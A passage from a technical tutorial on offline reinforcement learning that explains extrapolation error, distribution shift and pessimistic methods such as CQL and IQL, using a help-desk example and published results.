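This has the same form as the doubly robust estimator, but the weights come from similarity of meaning rather than probabilities. The table gives the average error in the estimated win rate, where 0.05 is five percentage points. The researchers used DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model, as a judge on its own.

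| Model under evaluation | Importance sampling | Doubly robust | DeepSeek-V3.1 | OTROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet mixed with human answers | 0.263 | 0.129 | 0.164 | 0.071 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.273 | 0.125 | 0.159 | 0.103 |
| GPT-4 | 0.414 | 0.088 | 0.153 | 0.049 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.272 | 0.065 | 0.228 | 0.010 |

The improvement is clear for the two GPT models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OTROPE's error varied so much over the ten repetitions (a standard deviation of 0.077) that its lead over the doubly robust estimate may be due to chance. Errors of five or ten points are large enough to reverse the ranking of two good models.

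The method assumes that the old answers cover the same region of meanings as the new ones, and that the panel's errors change smoothly across that region. This is the same kind of assumption as the limit on how fast success rates can change between similar replies, and the old labels can't confirm it for the new answers. The method can also require a great many labels, because one term in its error bound shrinks like $n^{-1/d_0}$, where $d_0$ is roughly the number of independent ways in which the answers vary in meaning. If $d_0$ is 10, halving that term takes about a thousand times as many labels. Smoothness is hardest to defend where a small change decides whether an answer is right. Two solutions to an arithmetic problem may differ in a single digit and have almost the same representation, but if the panel misses the digit, its error changes sharply between them.

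## Extrapolation error and distribution shift: how learned policies leave the data

So far we have used the log to evaluate policies that came from elsewhere. Offline reinforcement learning also uses the log to produce a policy, usually by learning a Q-function from it and choosing the actions with the highest values. To improve on the policy that generated the log, the new policy must act differently in some situations, and the log contains less evidence about what will happen there.

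*Extrapolation error* is a wrong value estimate for an action that is not in the log. A model fitted to the help desk's log might predict that reply C solves 90% of problems when it really solves 10%, and this estimate is wrong before anyone sends reply C. *Distribution shift* occurs when the policy reaches situations that are not in the log. If a new policy asks customers for a screenshot and the old policy never did, the new policy will soon have to answer customers who have sent one, and the log contains no such conversations.

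Extrapolation error and distribution shift can each occur without the other. When every customer gets a single reply, a wrong value for C causes no distribution shift, because the next customer's question doesn't depend on the last reply. A cloned policy has no Q-function, so it has no wrong values, but one mistake can still take it into a state that isn't in the log.

In long tasks, unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar states make each other worse. The policy chooses an action because its value is overestimated, and the action leads to an unfamiliar state. There, the value of every action is extrapolated, so the next choice is more likely to be bad and to lead further from the log. Levine and colleagues call both problems distributional shift, but point out that they arise at different times. Unfamiliar actions cause errors during training, because the algorithm needs values for them at every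 update. Standard algorithms train only on states from the log, so unfamiliar states cause no problems until the policy runs.

### One error in the Q-learning update

Q-learning goes through the logged lines again and again. Each line contains a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, and the algorithm uses them to adjust one value:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)$$

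The step size $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the value moves towards the *target* in the large brackets. Fitted Q-evaluation, which estimates the value of a given policy, averages over the actions that policy would take in the next state $s'$. Q-learning estimates the value of the best policy, so it instead takes the maximum over every action available in $s'$, including those that nobody has ever taken there.

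Suppose help desk conversations can now take two turns. The desk answers a new message either with reply B, which ends the conversation and solves 80% of problems, or with a question. After a question, it has always sent reply A, which solves 50% of problems. It has never sent reply D at that point, which would solve only 10%, but the Q-function gives D a value of 0.95. A solved problem earns a reward of 1, and there is no discounting.

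| Action | In the log? | Correct value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| B at once | Yes | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A after a question | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D after a question | No | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Ask a question | Yes | 0.50 | 0.95 |

Asking a question earns no reward by itself, so its target is the larger of 0.50 and 0.95. The learned value of asking a question is therefore wrong even if the log contains thousands of questions. The resulting policy asks every customer a question, then sends D, and solves 10% of problems.

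If the Q-function had put D's value too low, the maximum would have been A's correct 0.50 and the error would have done no harm. Errors can therefore push the target up even if they are as often negative as positive. Suppose that ten unlogged actions are all truly worth $q$ points, and that their estimates have independent errors $\varepsilon_i$ from a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average of the ten estimates is about right, but

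$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{i}\,(q + \varepsilon_i)\right] \approx q + 1.54$$

With a hundred such actions, the excess is about 2.5. The same winner's curse makes the best-looking of twenty policies perform worse than its estimate, but here it happens during training, and the inflated value becomes the target for the previous step. With a discount factor of 0.9, an excess of about 1.5 makes the value of the action that led to this state about 1.4 too high, and the value of the action before that about 1.2 too high, even if the algorithm makes no further errors.

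When actions are continuous, such as how much torque to apply to each of a robot's joints, an algorithm cannot list them all and compare their values. *Actor-critic* algorithms instead train a second network, the actor, to produce the action with the highest value under the Q-function, the critic. This training searches for the critic's highest value, which may well be an error where data are thin.

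### Why trying the action corrects the error

If the help desk could still run new checks, it would soon discover that D's value is too high. With a step size of 0.1, two failures lower it from 0.95 to 0.77. Further updates use that lower value to bring the question's value below B's 0.80, and the policy returns to B. Overestimates can even be useful online, because they lead the policy to try unfamiliar actions, some of which turn out to be good.

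A fixed log contains no line in which the desk sends D after a question, so no update ever compares D's value with an outcome. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), who introduced the term "extrapolation error" in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, prove that when a table holds a separate value for each state and action, Q-learning on the log finds the best policy for an imaginary task. In that task, actions lead to next states as often as they did in the log, and any unlogged action ends the episode with a reward equal to its initial value in the table. The policy will therefore never send D if the table started with all zeros, and will always send it if the table started with all ones.

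When a neural network estimates the values, each update to a logged action's value also changes the values of similar actions, so unlogged actions don't keep their starting values. But no logged reward directly corrects the values of unlogged actions.

Levine and colleagues describe a robot that learned to grasp objects by Q-learning on 580,000 logged grasps. It succeeded 87% of the time, and 96% of the time after training on another 28,000 grasps of its own. Less than 5% more data cut the failure rate from 13% to 4%. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from correcting overestimates, since fresh data help in other ways too. The 87% result shows that plain Q-learning can do well on a fixed log, though this log came from many earlier experiments and so probably contained a wide range of grasps.

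### Learners that did worse than the policy in their log

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm, performs when it can't interact with the environment. Their main task was Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward. They gave the algorithm three kinds of data.

| Data | How the researchers collected them | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | A DDPG agent trained for 1 million steps with strong random noise in its actions, and they kept every step | Unstable values and poor performance |
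| Concurrent | One agent acted for 1 million steps with mild noise, while a second agent learned from the same records | The second agent did worse in every trial |
| Imitation | A fully trained agent acted for 1 million steps | The learner soon left the expert's actions and failed |

The concurrent experiment is the most revealing because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data, so the quality of neither can explain the gap. But only one agent chose the actions. When its Q-function overestimated an action's value, that agent tried the action and the outcome was added to the data. The other agent could overestimate a different action that the data might never include. The acting agent's value estimates stayed stable while the other's diverged. Training a language model on old answers can become unstable for a related reason.

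DDPG also failed on expert data, even though copying the log would have been enough to do well. An expert rarely makes mistakes, so its log contains few examples of bad actions with low rewards. DDPG soon found actions that the expert never took and to which its Q-function assigned higher values.

Fujimoto and colleagues trace extrapolation error to three related causes. First, if the log contains nothing similar to an action, the estimate of that action's value can be arbitrarily bad. Second, if outcomes are partly random, a few logged outcomes may misrepresent what usually follows. Third, training gives every logged line equal weight, so the Q-function becomes most accurate for whatever the behaviour policy did most often, as do the reward predictions in the direct method.

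This kind of failure can occur even when there are only a few possible actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) describes tests on Atari games, where the player picks from a short list of joystick moves. The log for each game came from a single policy. Existing algorithms did worse than that policy, and worse than ordinary deep Q-learning that could play the game as it learned. The algorithms with the best scores also had stable value estimates, which is consistent with extrapolation error causing the failure.

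### Why more of the same data does not help

More data does not always help a learner that does well on its training data and badly afterwards. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) trained another actor-critic algorithm, SAC, to control a simulated running robot, using expert logs of different sizes. The learned policies earned negative total rewards while their Q-functions predicted enormous positive ones, and larger logs did not close the gap. More data usually reduces *overfitting*, in which a model fits the accidents of a small sample, so this result suggests that the failure had another cause.

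Overfitting and extrapolation error differ in where the function is wrong. An overfitted function predicts badly on new lines from the same source, so testing it on a held-out part of the log will expose the problem. A Q-function with large extrapolation errors may predict such lines very well, because they contain the same kinds of action as its training data. But the policy then relies on its estimates for other actions. More lines from the same expert give as little information about those actions as more help-desk lines give about reply C, whereas lines from a more varied policy could help a great deal.

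Levine and colleagues argue that bad data does not explain most failures of offline Q-learning, because cloning the best part of the log usually works better than Q-learning on all of it. The log therefore contains good behaviour that Q-learning fails to use.

Kumar and colleagues also mapped the errors in a small grid world. The task was to get from the top-left corner to the bottom-left one, but the behaviour policy usually went to the bottom right, with occasional random moves. Under ordinary Q-learning, large errors started in squares where the log had little data and spread to squares where it had plenty. When the researchers computed the values of the behaviour policy itself, the errors spread less, but those values were for a policy that usually went to the wrong corner. Methods that keep the policy near the log or lower the values of unlogged actions are meant to fall between these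 two approaches.

### How small errors grow over a long task

Kumar and colleagues describe the growth of errors with an inequality. Let $\zeta_k(s,a)$ be the difference between the learned and the true value after $k$ rounds of Q-learning, and let $\delta_k(s,a)$ be the error that the function makes in fitting its targets in round $k$. Then

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\right]$$

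The error in each value estimate is the discounted error from the values after it plus a new error. If no new error exceeds $\delta$, the total error in the long run is at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This bound is $10\delta$ for a discount factor of 0.9 and $100\delta$ for 0.99.

The example with ten actions shows how the total builds up. Suppose that every state offers ten equally good actions that lead to the same next state, and that each estimate has a fresh standard normal error on top of what it inherits. With a discount factor of 0.9, the highest value in a state is too high by the following amounts:

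| Steps from the end | Average overestimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 10.0 |
| Very many | 15.4 |

Overestimating every action in a state by the same amount would not change the policy, because the actions would keep the same ranking. The policy goes wrong when one action inherits more error than another, as the question did in the help desk example.

Mistakes also accumulate when the policy runs, even if it was learned without a Q-function. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with an unusually favorable case, in which the log gives the correct action for every state it records. Suppose a policy cloned from that log errs on average once in a thousand steps in states like those in the log. Suppose also that after its first mistake it never returns to such states and gets every remaining step wrong. It will then make an average of about 4.9 mistakes in an episode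 of 100 steps and about 18.8 in an episode of 200, so doubling the length almost quadruples the mistakes.

Suppose an expert could label the states that the policy itself reaches, and the policy learned to err only once in a thousand steps there too. The averages would then be 0.1 and 0.2. In general, if $\varepsilon$ is the error rate and $H$ the number of steps, the best possible guarantee grows like $\varepsilon H^2$ for the fixed log and like $\varepsilon H$ with the new labels. These are worst cases, and many real tasks let a policy recover from an error. For example, a customer who gets a confusing reply may ask again.

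### What limits performance once the values are sound

Most later work on these failures tried to improve the Q-function. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) asked in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* whether the Q-function was still the best thing to improve. A learned policy may perform poorly because its Q-function is inaccurate, because the training procedure makes poor use of an accurate Q-function, or because the policy handles new states badly. They compared these causes in 15,488 training runs on eight simulated environments, separately varying the amount of data used to train the Q-function and the policy.

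Turning a Q-function into a policy is called *policy extraction*. One popular method, AWR, clones the logged actions but gives more weight to those with high values:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\alpha(Q(s,a)-V(s))}\,\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

Here $V(s)$ is the value of the state, so an action better than usual gets a weight above 1, and $\alpha$ now sets how strongly the values count. Another method, DDPG+BC, changes the policy's action in whatever direction raises the Q-function, while a cloning term holds it near the log:

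$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s,\mu^\pi(s)) + \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

where $\mu^\pi(s)$ is the policy's average action and a larger $\alpha$ means more cloning. A third, SfBC, draws several actions from a cloned policy and takes the one with the highest value. The table gives average scores on two of the tasks, whose scales differ. IQL and SARSA are ways of learning the Q-function. IQL estimates the value of the best logged behaviour, and SARSA the value of the behaviour policy.

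| Task | Q-function | AWR | DDPG+BC | SfBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot, exploratory data | IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Walking robot, exploratory data | SARSA | 94 | 193 | 125 |
| Large maze | IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Large maze | SARSA | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the walking robot, changing the extraction method nearly doubled the score, while changing how the Q-function was learned hardly affected it. In the large maze, where rewards are rare and the routes long, the score depended instead on how the Q-function was learned. DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and Q-function.

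Two weaknesses of AWR help explain this. It can only blend actions from the log, whereas DDPG+BC can move somewhat beyond them if the Q-function rises in that direction. AWR's weights can also be very unequal. A line with a weight of $e^{10}$ counts almost 3,000 times as much as one with a weight of $e^{2}$, so the policy may in effect learn from a small part of the log and overfit to it.

To study new states, Park and colleagues measured how far each policy's actions were from a near-optimal expert's on three sets of states: those used for training, others from the same log, and those the policy reached when it ran. They then let the policies continue learning online. In many environments, accuracy improved on the states the policy reached but stayed flat on both sets of logged states, and only accuracy on the reached states predicted performance well. The offline policies had apparently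 already learned most of what they could about the logged states, and distribution shift was the larger remaining problem.

This doesn't contradict the experiments of 2018 and 2019, because the 2024 study learned the Q-function with methods that avoid evaluating unlogged actions. Those methods largely removed the error that had ruined DDPG and SAC. Extrapolation error is the main problem for an algorithm that does nothing about it, but other weaknesses matter more once an algorithm handles it well.

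If data is still being collected, the results favour varied behaviour over expert behaviour. Park and colleagues added different amounts of noise to an expert's actions during collection. Policies trained on the noisier logs generally did better, even though these contained worse actions, because the logs covered more of the states the policies later encountered.

If the log is closed, the Q-function can still adjust the policy while it runs. The simplest version in the study takes the policy's action and moves it a small step in the direction that raises its value:

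$$a \leftarrow a + \beta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

This improved results on many of the eight tasks tested. The method uses no new rewards, so it depends on the Q-function being roughly right in states missing from the log. We can't check this from the log. We also can't use the log to compute the accuracy measure that predicted performance so well, because that requires running the policy and knowing what an expert would do.

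### Task length and very large logs

Much of the early evidence comes from short or simple tasks. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) notes that methods had saturated the older D4RL collection of offline tasks by 2024. Many researchers have since moved to harder tasks. For *OGBench*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) assembled 85 datasets from eight types of environment, including mazes, puzzles and robot arms that move objects. In most of the tasks, the policy must reach a given goal. In some, it must combine parts of different logged episodes into a route that no episode contains.

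Scores on these tasks still vary widely. *Retimed Bellman Flows* (2026) lists results for eight methods on tasks in which a robot arm rearranges two cubes. The best score is 97% on one task and 30% on another. For its own method, the paper reports results from the best snapshot of each training run, but someone with only a log would have no sure way to identify that snapshot.

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether much larger logs would solve the harder tasks. They generated up to a billion logged steps for each of four OGBench tasks, a thousand times the usual amount. In one task a robot arm arranges eight cubes, two are versions of the puzzle Lights Out, and in the last a simulated humanoid moves through a giant maze. The researchers left out goals that might require the policy to handle unfamiliar situations, so that distribution shift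 would not confuse the results. To check that the logs were varied enough, they showed that the same data-collecting program produced enough data for versions with fewer objects. That evidence is indirect, since each extra cube multiplies the number of possible arrangements.

None of the four standard methods solved all four tasks, and all failed completely with eight cubes. Performance often levelled off far below 100% as the logs grew. Networks up to 35 times larger helped on some tasks but were not enough.

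Their explanation is the number of steps over which errors can build up. They tested it with a simulated combination lock, a row of states with two possible actions in each. The right action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The log covered every state and action evenly, so there were no unlogged actions to overrate. The researchers compared ordinary Q-learning with a version that adds up $n = 64$ logged rewards before relying on its own estimate:

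$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^n \max_{a} Q(s_{t+n},a)$$

As the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 states, ordinary Q-learning got worse much faster than the 64-step version. Its values matched their targets about as well, but they were much further from the true values, and the errors grew with distance from the goal. Small mismatches at each step can add up to a large error. If each of 512 values were 0.1 higher than the next one implied, the last would be 0.1 too high and the first about 51 too high. Larger networks and lower learning rates made little difference.

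The 64-step sum counts the rewards of whatever the behaviour policy did during those steps, so it undervalues a good action that the behaviour policy followed with bad ones. Zheng, Zhan and Yan (2026), in *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching*, show this in a four-by-four grid with two logged routes. The best route starts along one of them and then switches to the other. A three-step sum gives the correct first move a low value because the logged route that began with it ran into a penalty two moves later. Their method, VAST, learns how much reward lies between pairs of states and then chooses how many steps to combine at each point. Across 50 OGBench tasks, it matched or beat methods with a fixed number of steps, with the largest gains on long and complicated tasks.

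Another remedy is to divide the task. SHARSA, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2025, samples several possible subgoals from a cloned policy, picks the one with the highest value, and uses another cloned policy to move towards it. In that study, only SHARSA and a close variant made real progress on all four tasks, though neither mastered them all.

Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, reduce the number of times that one estimate depends on another. Their method, DCRL, splits a logged route in half, splits the halves again, and continues down to single steps. It learns the values of the shortest pieces first. If $V(s,g)$ is the discount factor raised to the number of steps from state $s$ to goal $g$, and $w$ is the midpoint of the logged route, then

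$$V(s,g) = V(s,w)\,V(w,g)$$

If pieces of up to 64 steps are learned directly, the chain of estimates for a 2,048-step route has 5 links instead of 31. The formula doesn't take a maximum, so it can't select for overestimates, but it gives only the length of the logged route. DCRL therefore also trains on a separate objective for finding shorter routes across episodes.

The table compares success rates on five of the hardest OGBench tasks. Each log contains a billion steps, except the one for the four-cube task, which contains 100 million.

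| Task | Cloning | One-step values | Multi-step values | SHARSA | DCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid in a giant maze | 0% | 3% | 78% | 42% | 93% |
| Lights Out, 4 by 5 | 0% | 19% | 92% | 90% | 100% |
| Lights Out, 4 by 6 | 0% | 13% | 53% | 55% | 87% |
| Four cubes | 1% | 20% | 21% | 74% | 37% |
| Eight cubes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 5% |
| Average | 0% | 11% | 49% | 55% | 64% |

When Jeon and Lee trained the long pieces before the short ones, success in the giant maze fell from 93% to 18%, as one would expect if long-range values inherit the errors of short-range ones. They also tried replacing the fixed midpoint with the one that had the highest estimated value. This reintroduces the maximum, and it lowered average success on ten other tasks from 68% to 62%.

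The cube tasks are shorter than the giant maze, yet DCRL does far worse on them, so length can't be the whole explanation. SHARSA's subgoals seem to help on the cube tasks, but nobody has yet explained how. DCRL also assumes that an action in a given state always has the same result, which would not be true at a help desk or in a hospital.

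## Pessimism: keeping to what the log supports

*Pessimism* is the usual remedy for overestimated values in offline reinforcement learning. The learner lowers each estimate before comparing actions, with larger reductions for estimates supported by less data.

### A penalty for thin evidence

Suppose the help desk also sent another reply, E, four times in the log, and it worked every time. A simple pessimistic rule subtracts $1/\sqrt{n}$ from each reply's success rate, where $n$ is the number of times the desk sent it.

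| Reply | Times sent | Success rate | Penalty | Lowered rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| B | 100 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| E | 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A greedy rule, which takes the highest success rate, picks reply E, while the pessimistic rule picks reply B. The pessimistic rule never picks reply C, because the penalty for a reply with no data has no upper limit.

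Four successes in a row are weak evidence. A reply that works half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of producing them, and if the log contained ten such replies, each sent four times, the chance that at least one succeeded every time would be 48%. Under the pessimistic rule, E would need twelve successes without a failure to overtake B.

### Why the coverage of bad replies stops mattering

Write $\hat q(a)$ for a reply's logged success rate, $q(a)$ for its true rate and $\Gamma(a)$ for the penalty. Suppose the penalties are large enough that every logged rate is within $\Gamma(a)$ of the truth. If $a^*$ is the best reply and $\hat a$ is the one the rule picks, then

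$$q(a^*) - q(\hat a) \;\le\; q(a^*) - \left[\hat q(\hat a) - \Gamma(\hat a)\right] \;\le\; q(a^*) - \left[\hat q(a^*) - \Gamma(a^*)\right] \;\le\; 2\,\Gamma(a^*)$$

The first step holds because a lowered rate is never above the true one. The second holds because the rule picks the reply with the highest lowered rate. The third holds because the best reply's logged rate is at most $\Gamma(a^*)$ below its true rate, and the rule then subtracts another $\Gamma(a^*)$.

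The bound no longer includes the penalty for the chosen reply. If B is the best reply, the loss is at most 0.2, however many rarely tried replies the log contains. For the greedy rule, the same reasoning only bounds the loss by $\Gamma(a^*) + \Gamma(\hat a)$, which is 0.6 if the rule picks E.

This also explains the coverage coefficient in Rashidinejad and colleagues' guarantee. A log of $N$ lines contains the best reply about $N/C^*$ times, so $2\,\Gamma(a^*)$ is about $2\sqrt{C^*/N}$. The survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out that any other reply can replace $a^*$ in the argument, so the rule can still match a well-covered reply when the best one is poorly covered.

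### Pessimism over many steps

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the rule to sequences of decisions. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last step of the task and works backwards. At each step it does the following:

1. It estimates the value of every action from the logged rewards and the values already computed for the next step.
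2. It subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ that is larger where the log has less data, and replaces any negative result with zero.
3. It chooses the action with the highest remaining value, and passes that value back to the step before.

In the earlier two-turn example, an inflated value for the unlogged reply D led the policy to ask every customer a question. Here D's value falls to zero. Asking a question is then worth at most the 0.50 that reply A earns, so the policy sends B at once.

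Jin and colleagues split the loss of any learned policy into three parts: overestimates along the path that the learned policy takes, underestimates along the path that the best policy takes, and any failure to choose the action with the highest estimate. If the penalties are large enough, there are no overestimates, so the first part can't add to the loss. The algorithm always takes the highest estimate, so the third can't either. That leaves

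$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 2\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\right]$$

The average is over the states and actions of the best policy $\pi^*$, so gaps elsewhere in the log don't matter.

Counting visits is impossible when there are too many states to list. If rewards and transitions are linear in a known list of features $\phi(s,a)$, Jin and colleagues use the penalty

$$\Gamma(s,a) = \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top \Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)}, \qquad \Lambda = I + \sum_i \phi(s_i,a_i)\,\phi(s_i,a_i)^\top$$

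The penalty for an action is small when logged actions had similar features. If every state and action has its own feature, the penalty becomes $\beta/\sqrt{n+1}$, which is almost the help desk's rule. The paper proves that in this linear setting no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The guarantee requires no minimum coverage, but it is weak if the log misses the best policy.

In another approach, the learner keeps every Q-function that fits the log reasonably well and judges each policy by the lowest value any of them gives it, instead of penalizing each action separately. This method has strong guarantees, but finding the lowest value is hard with neural networks. According to the 2025 survey, practical versions replace this step with ordinary Q-learning-style updates, which breaks the guarantees.

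*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example of why a learner has to look ahead. A policy can go left, to a state where it is certain to earn 1, or right, to a state where one of two actions earns 1 and the other earns 0. The log contains both moves but neither of the two actions on the right. The best possible value of every state is 1, so a learner that knew all these values exactly might still go right and then have to guess. Zhan and colleagues prevent this by penalising policies whose visits to states and actions differ too much from those in the log.

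### BCQ, CQL and IQL

Most practical methods don't compute confidence bounds. They keep the policy near the log in cruder ways that work with large neural networks.

**BCQ**, which Fujimoto and colleagues introduced in 2018, limits which actions the policy may take. It trains a model to imitate the logged actions. In each state, it samples several candidate actions from that model, adjusts each one slightly, and picks the one with the highest Q-value. It chooses actions this way both when acting and when computing training targets, so an implausible action can't inflate a target.

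When there are few actions, a simpler version keeps only the actions whose propensity is at least a chosen fraction of the most common action's. At the help desk, B's propensity is 0.1 and A's is 0.9, a ratio of 0.11. A threshold of 0.1 therefore allows B, which the policy then always sends, while a threshold of 0.3 leaves only A.

**CQL**, or conservative Q-learning, lowers the values of unlogged actions. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues published it in 2020. It adds a penalty to the usual squared error:

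$$\min_Q\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_0}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[\left(Q(s,a) - y\right)^2\right]$$

Here $y$ is the Q-learning target, $\pi_0$ is the behaviour policy, and the states and actions come from the log. The logarithm is close to the highest value in the state, so minimising it mainly lowers the value of the action with the highest value. The term after the minus sign raises the values of logged actions. An action with a high value and no data is subject only to the lowering.

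With one kind of question, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(a) = \hat q(a) - \alpha\left(\frac{p(a)}{\pi_0(a)} - 1\right), \qquad p(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(a')}}$$

for logged replies, while the value of C falls without limit. For the original log, without reply E, the results are:

| $\alpha$ | Value of A | Value of B | Reply chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.59 | B |
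| 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.43 | A |

Doubling the penalty reverses the choice. The formula contains propensities but no counts, so a log a thousand times longer would give the same values. Anyone who wants the penalty to shrink as the log grows has to reduce $\alpha$ manually.

*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) gives the first analysis of how much data CQL needs when there are too many states to list in a table. It also shows that under some common assumptions alone, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed.

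**IQL**, or implicit Q-learning, which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine published in 2021, never asks for the value of an unlogged action. It replaces the maximum in the Q-learning target with a state value $V(s)$ that it fits to logged actions only:

$$\min_V\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[\,\left|\tau - \mathbf{1}\{Q(s,a) < V(s)\}\right|\left(Q(s,a)-V(s)\right)^2\right]$$

With $\tau = 0.5$, $V$ is the average value of the logged actions. A larger $\tau$ gives more weight to actions with values above $V$ than to those with values below it, which moves $V$ towards the value of the best logged action. At the help desk, $V$ is 0.53 for $\tau = 0.5$, 0.65 for $\tau = 0.9$ and 0.775 for $\tau = 0.99$.

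IQL then turns these values into a policy with AWR, the weighted cloning described earlier. The resulting policy never sends C. It sends B to 21% of customers if the weights are $e^{3(Q-V)}$ and to 69% if they are $e^{10(Q-V)}$.

### Asking for a high return

*Return-conditioned supervised learning* does not use a Q-function. The best-known version is the Decision Transformer, which Chen, Lu and colleagues introduced in 2021. It learns to predict the logged action from the state and the total reward earned in the rest of the episode. The user then specifies a high total, and the model produces the actions that usually preceded such totals in the log. Training is ordinary prediction with no maximization over estimated values, so it can't select an overestimated one.

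A high total may have come from luck. Suppose one action always earns 6 points, while another earns 10 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise. Every total of 10 in the log came from the second action. A model asked for 10 will therefore choose that action every time and earn an average of 1 point instead of 6.

Asking the model for success has a milder version of the same fault at the help desk. Of the 530 successes in the original log, 450 followed reply A, because the desk sent it so often. The model would therefore send A to 85% of customers and B to 15%, and solve about 55% of problems. Methods that use Q-functions avoid this because they average the good and bad outcomes of each action before comparing actions. Return-conditioning is safer when an action always has the same result, because a high total in the log then can't be due to luck.

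### What pessimism gives up

If reply E really solves every problem, the pessimistic rule loses 20 points by choosing B. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* makes the general point that the learned policy avoids poorly covered regions even if their true value is high. Someone with a fixed log never discovers that high value, because the policy doesn't try the avoided actions after deployment either.

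Pessimism maximises the worst possible success rate, but a cautious person might prefer to minimise the largest possible loss compared with the best choice. In the earlier example, where C solves either 10% or 90% of problems, the pessimistic policy always sends B and can lose 10 points, slightly more than a policy that sends C to one customer in eight can lose. The 2025 survey makes the same distinction and gives an example where randomising between two actions halves the worst-case loss.

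The strength of the penalty is also hard to choose. Suppose the desk subtracts $c/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$. It picks E if $c$ is below 0.5, B if $c$ is between 0.5 and 4.5, and A above that. The manager could try all three with live customers, but with only the log she would have to rely on estimates of each policy's value. The estimate for E is poor because the log has little data on it, which is also why E needs a penalty.

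Statistical theory gives a value for $c$, but that value is often too cautious, and for neural networks there may be no valid formula. *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2022), which studies rules for treating patients over time, notes that many pessimistic methods have such a setting and that their results depend heavily on how tight the uncertainty estimate is. It proposes a Bayesian method for choosing the degree of pessimism.

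### Good policies from wrong rewards

Keeping to the log may affect a policy more than the rewards do. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested this by training policies on logs with wrong rewards. They kept the states and actions but replaced the rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1.

They trained about 16,000 policies. The main experiments used CQL, IQL, the Decision Transformer and two more explicitly pessimistic methods, ATAC and PSPI, on 15 logs of simulated robots from the D4RL collection and 15 of a robot arm from the Meta-World collection. For each log and set of rewards, they trained ten policies with different random seeds and scored each policy by the true rewards it earned over 50 episodes.

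The table shows ATAC's average scores on five logs, on a scale where random actions score roughly 0 and an expert roughly 100. A "medium" log comes from a partly trained policy, a "replay" log comes from many policies of varying quality, and a "medium-expert" log mixes partly trained and expert behaviour.

| Log | Behaviour in the log | Cloning | True rewards | Zeros | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
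| Hopper, medium | 44 | 53 | 85 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| Hopper, medium replay | 15 | 27 | 102 | 66 | 77 | 48 |
| Two-legged walker, medium | 62 | 68 | 87 | 77 | 77 | 73 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 64 | 68 | 92 | 46 | 45 | 41 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 88 | 93 | 94 | 92 | 92 | 93 |

On the medium hopper log, all three kinds of wrong reward gave better policies than the true rewards. The true reward includes a bonus for staying upright, so the negated reward penalises staying upright. Even so, the policy trained on negated rewards stayed up for an average of 998 steps out of 1,000, compared with 457 for the episodes in the log. On the half-cheetah's medium-expert log, however, policies trained on wrong rewards performed much worse than simple cloning.

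The Decision Transformer scored between 62 and 64 on the medium hopper log with every set of rewards, so the rewards evidently made almost no difference there. But on the hopper's replay log, they raised its score from between 61 and 69 to 84.

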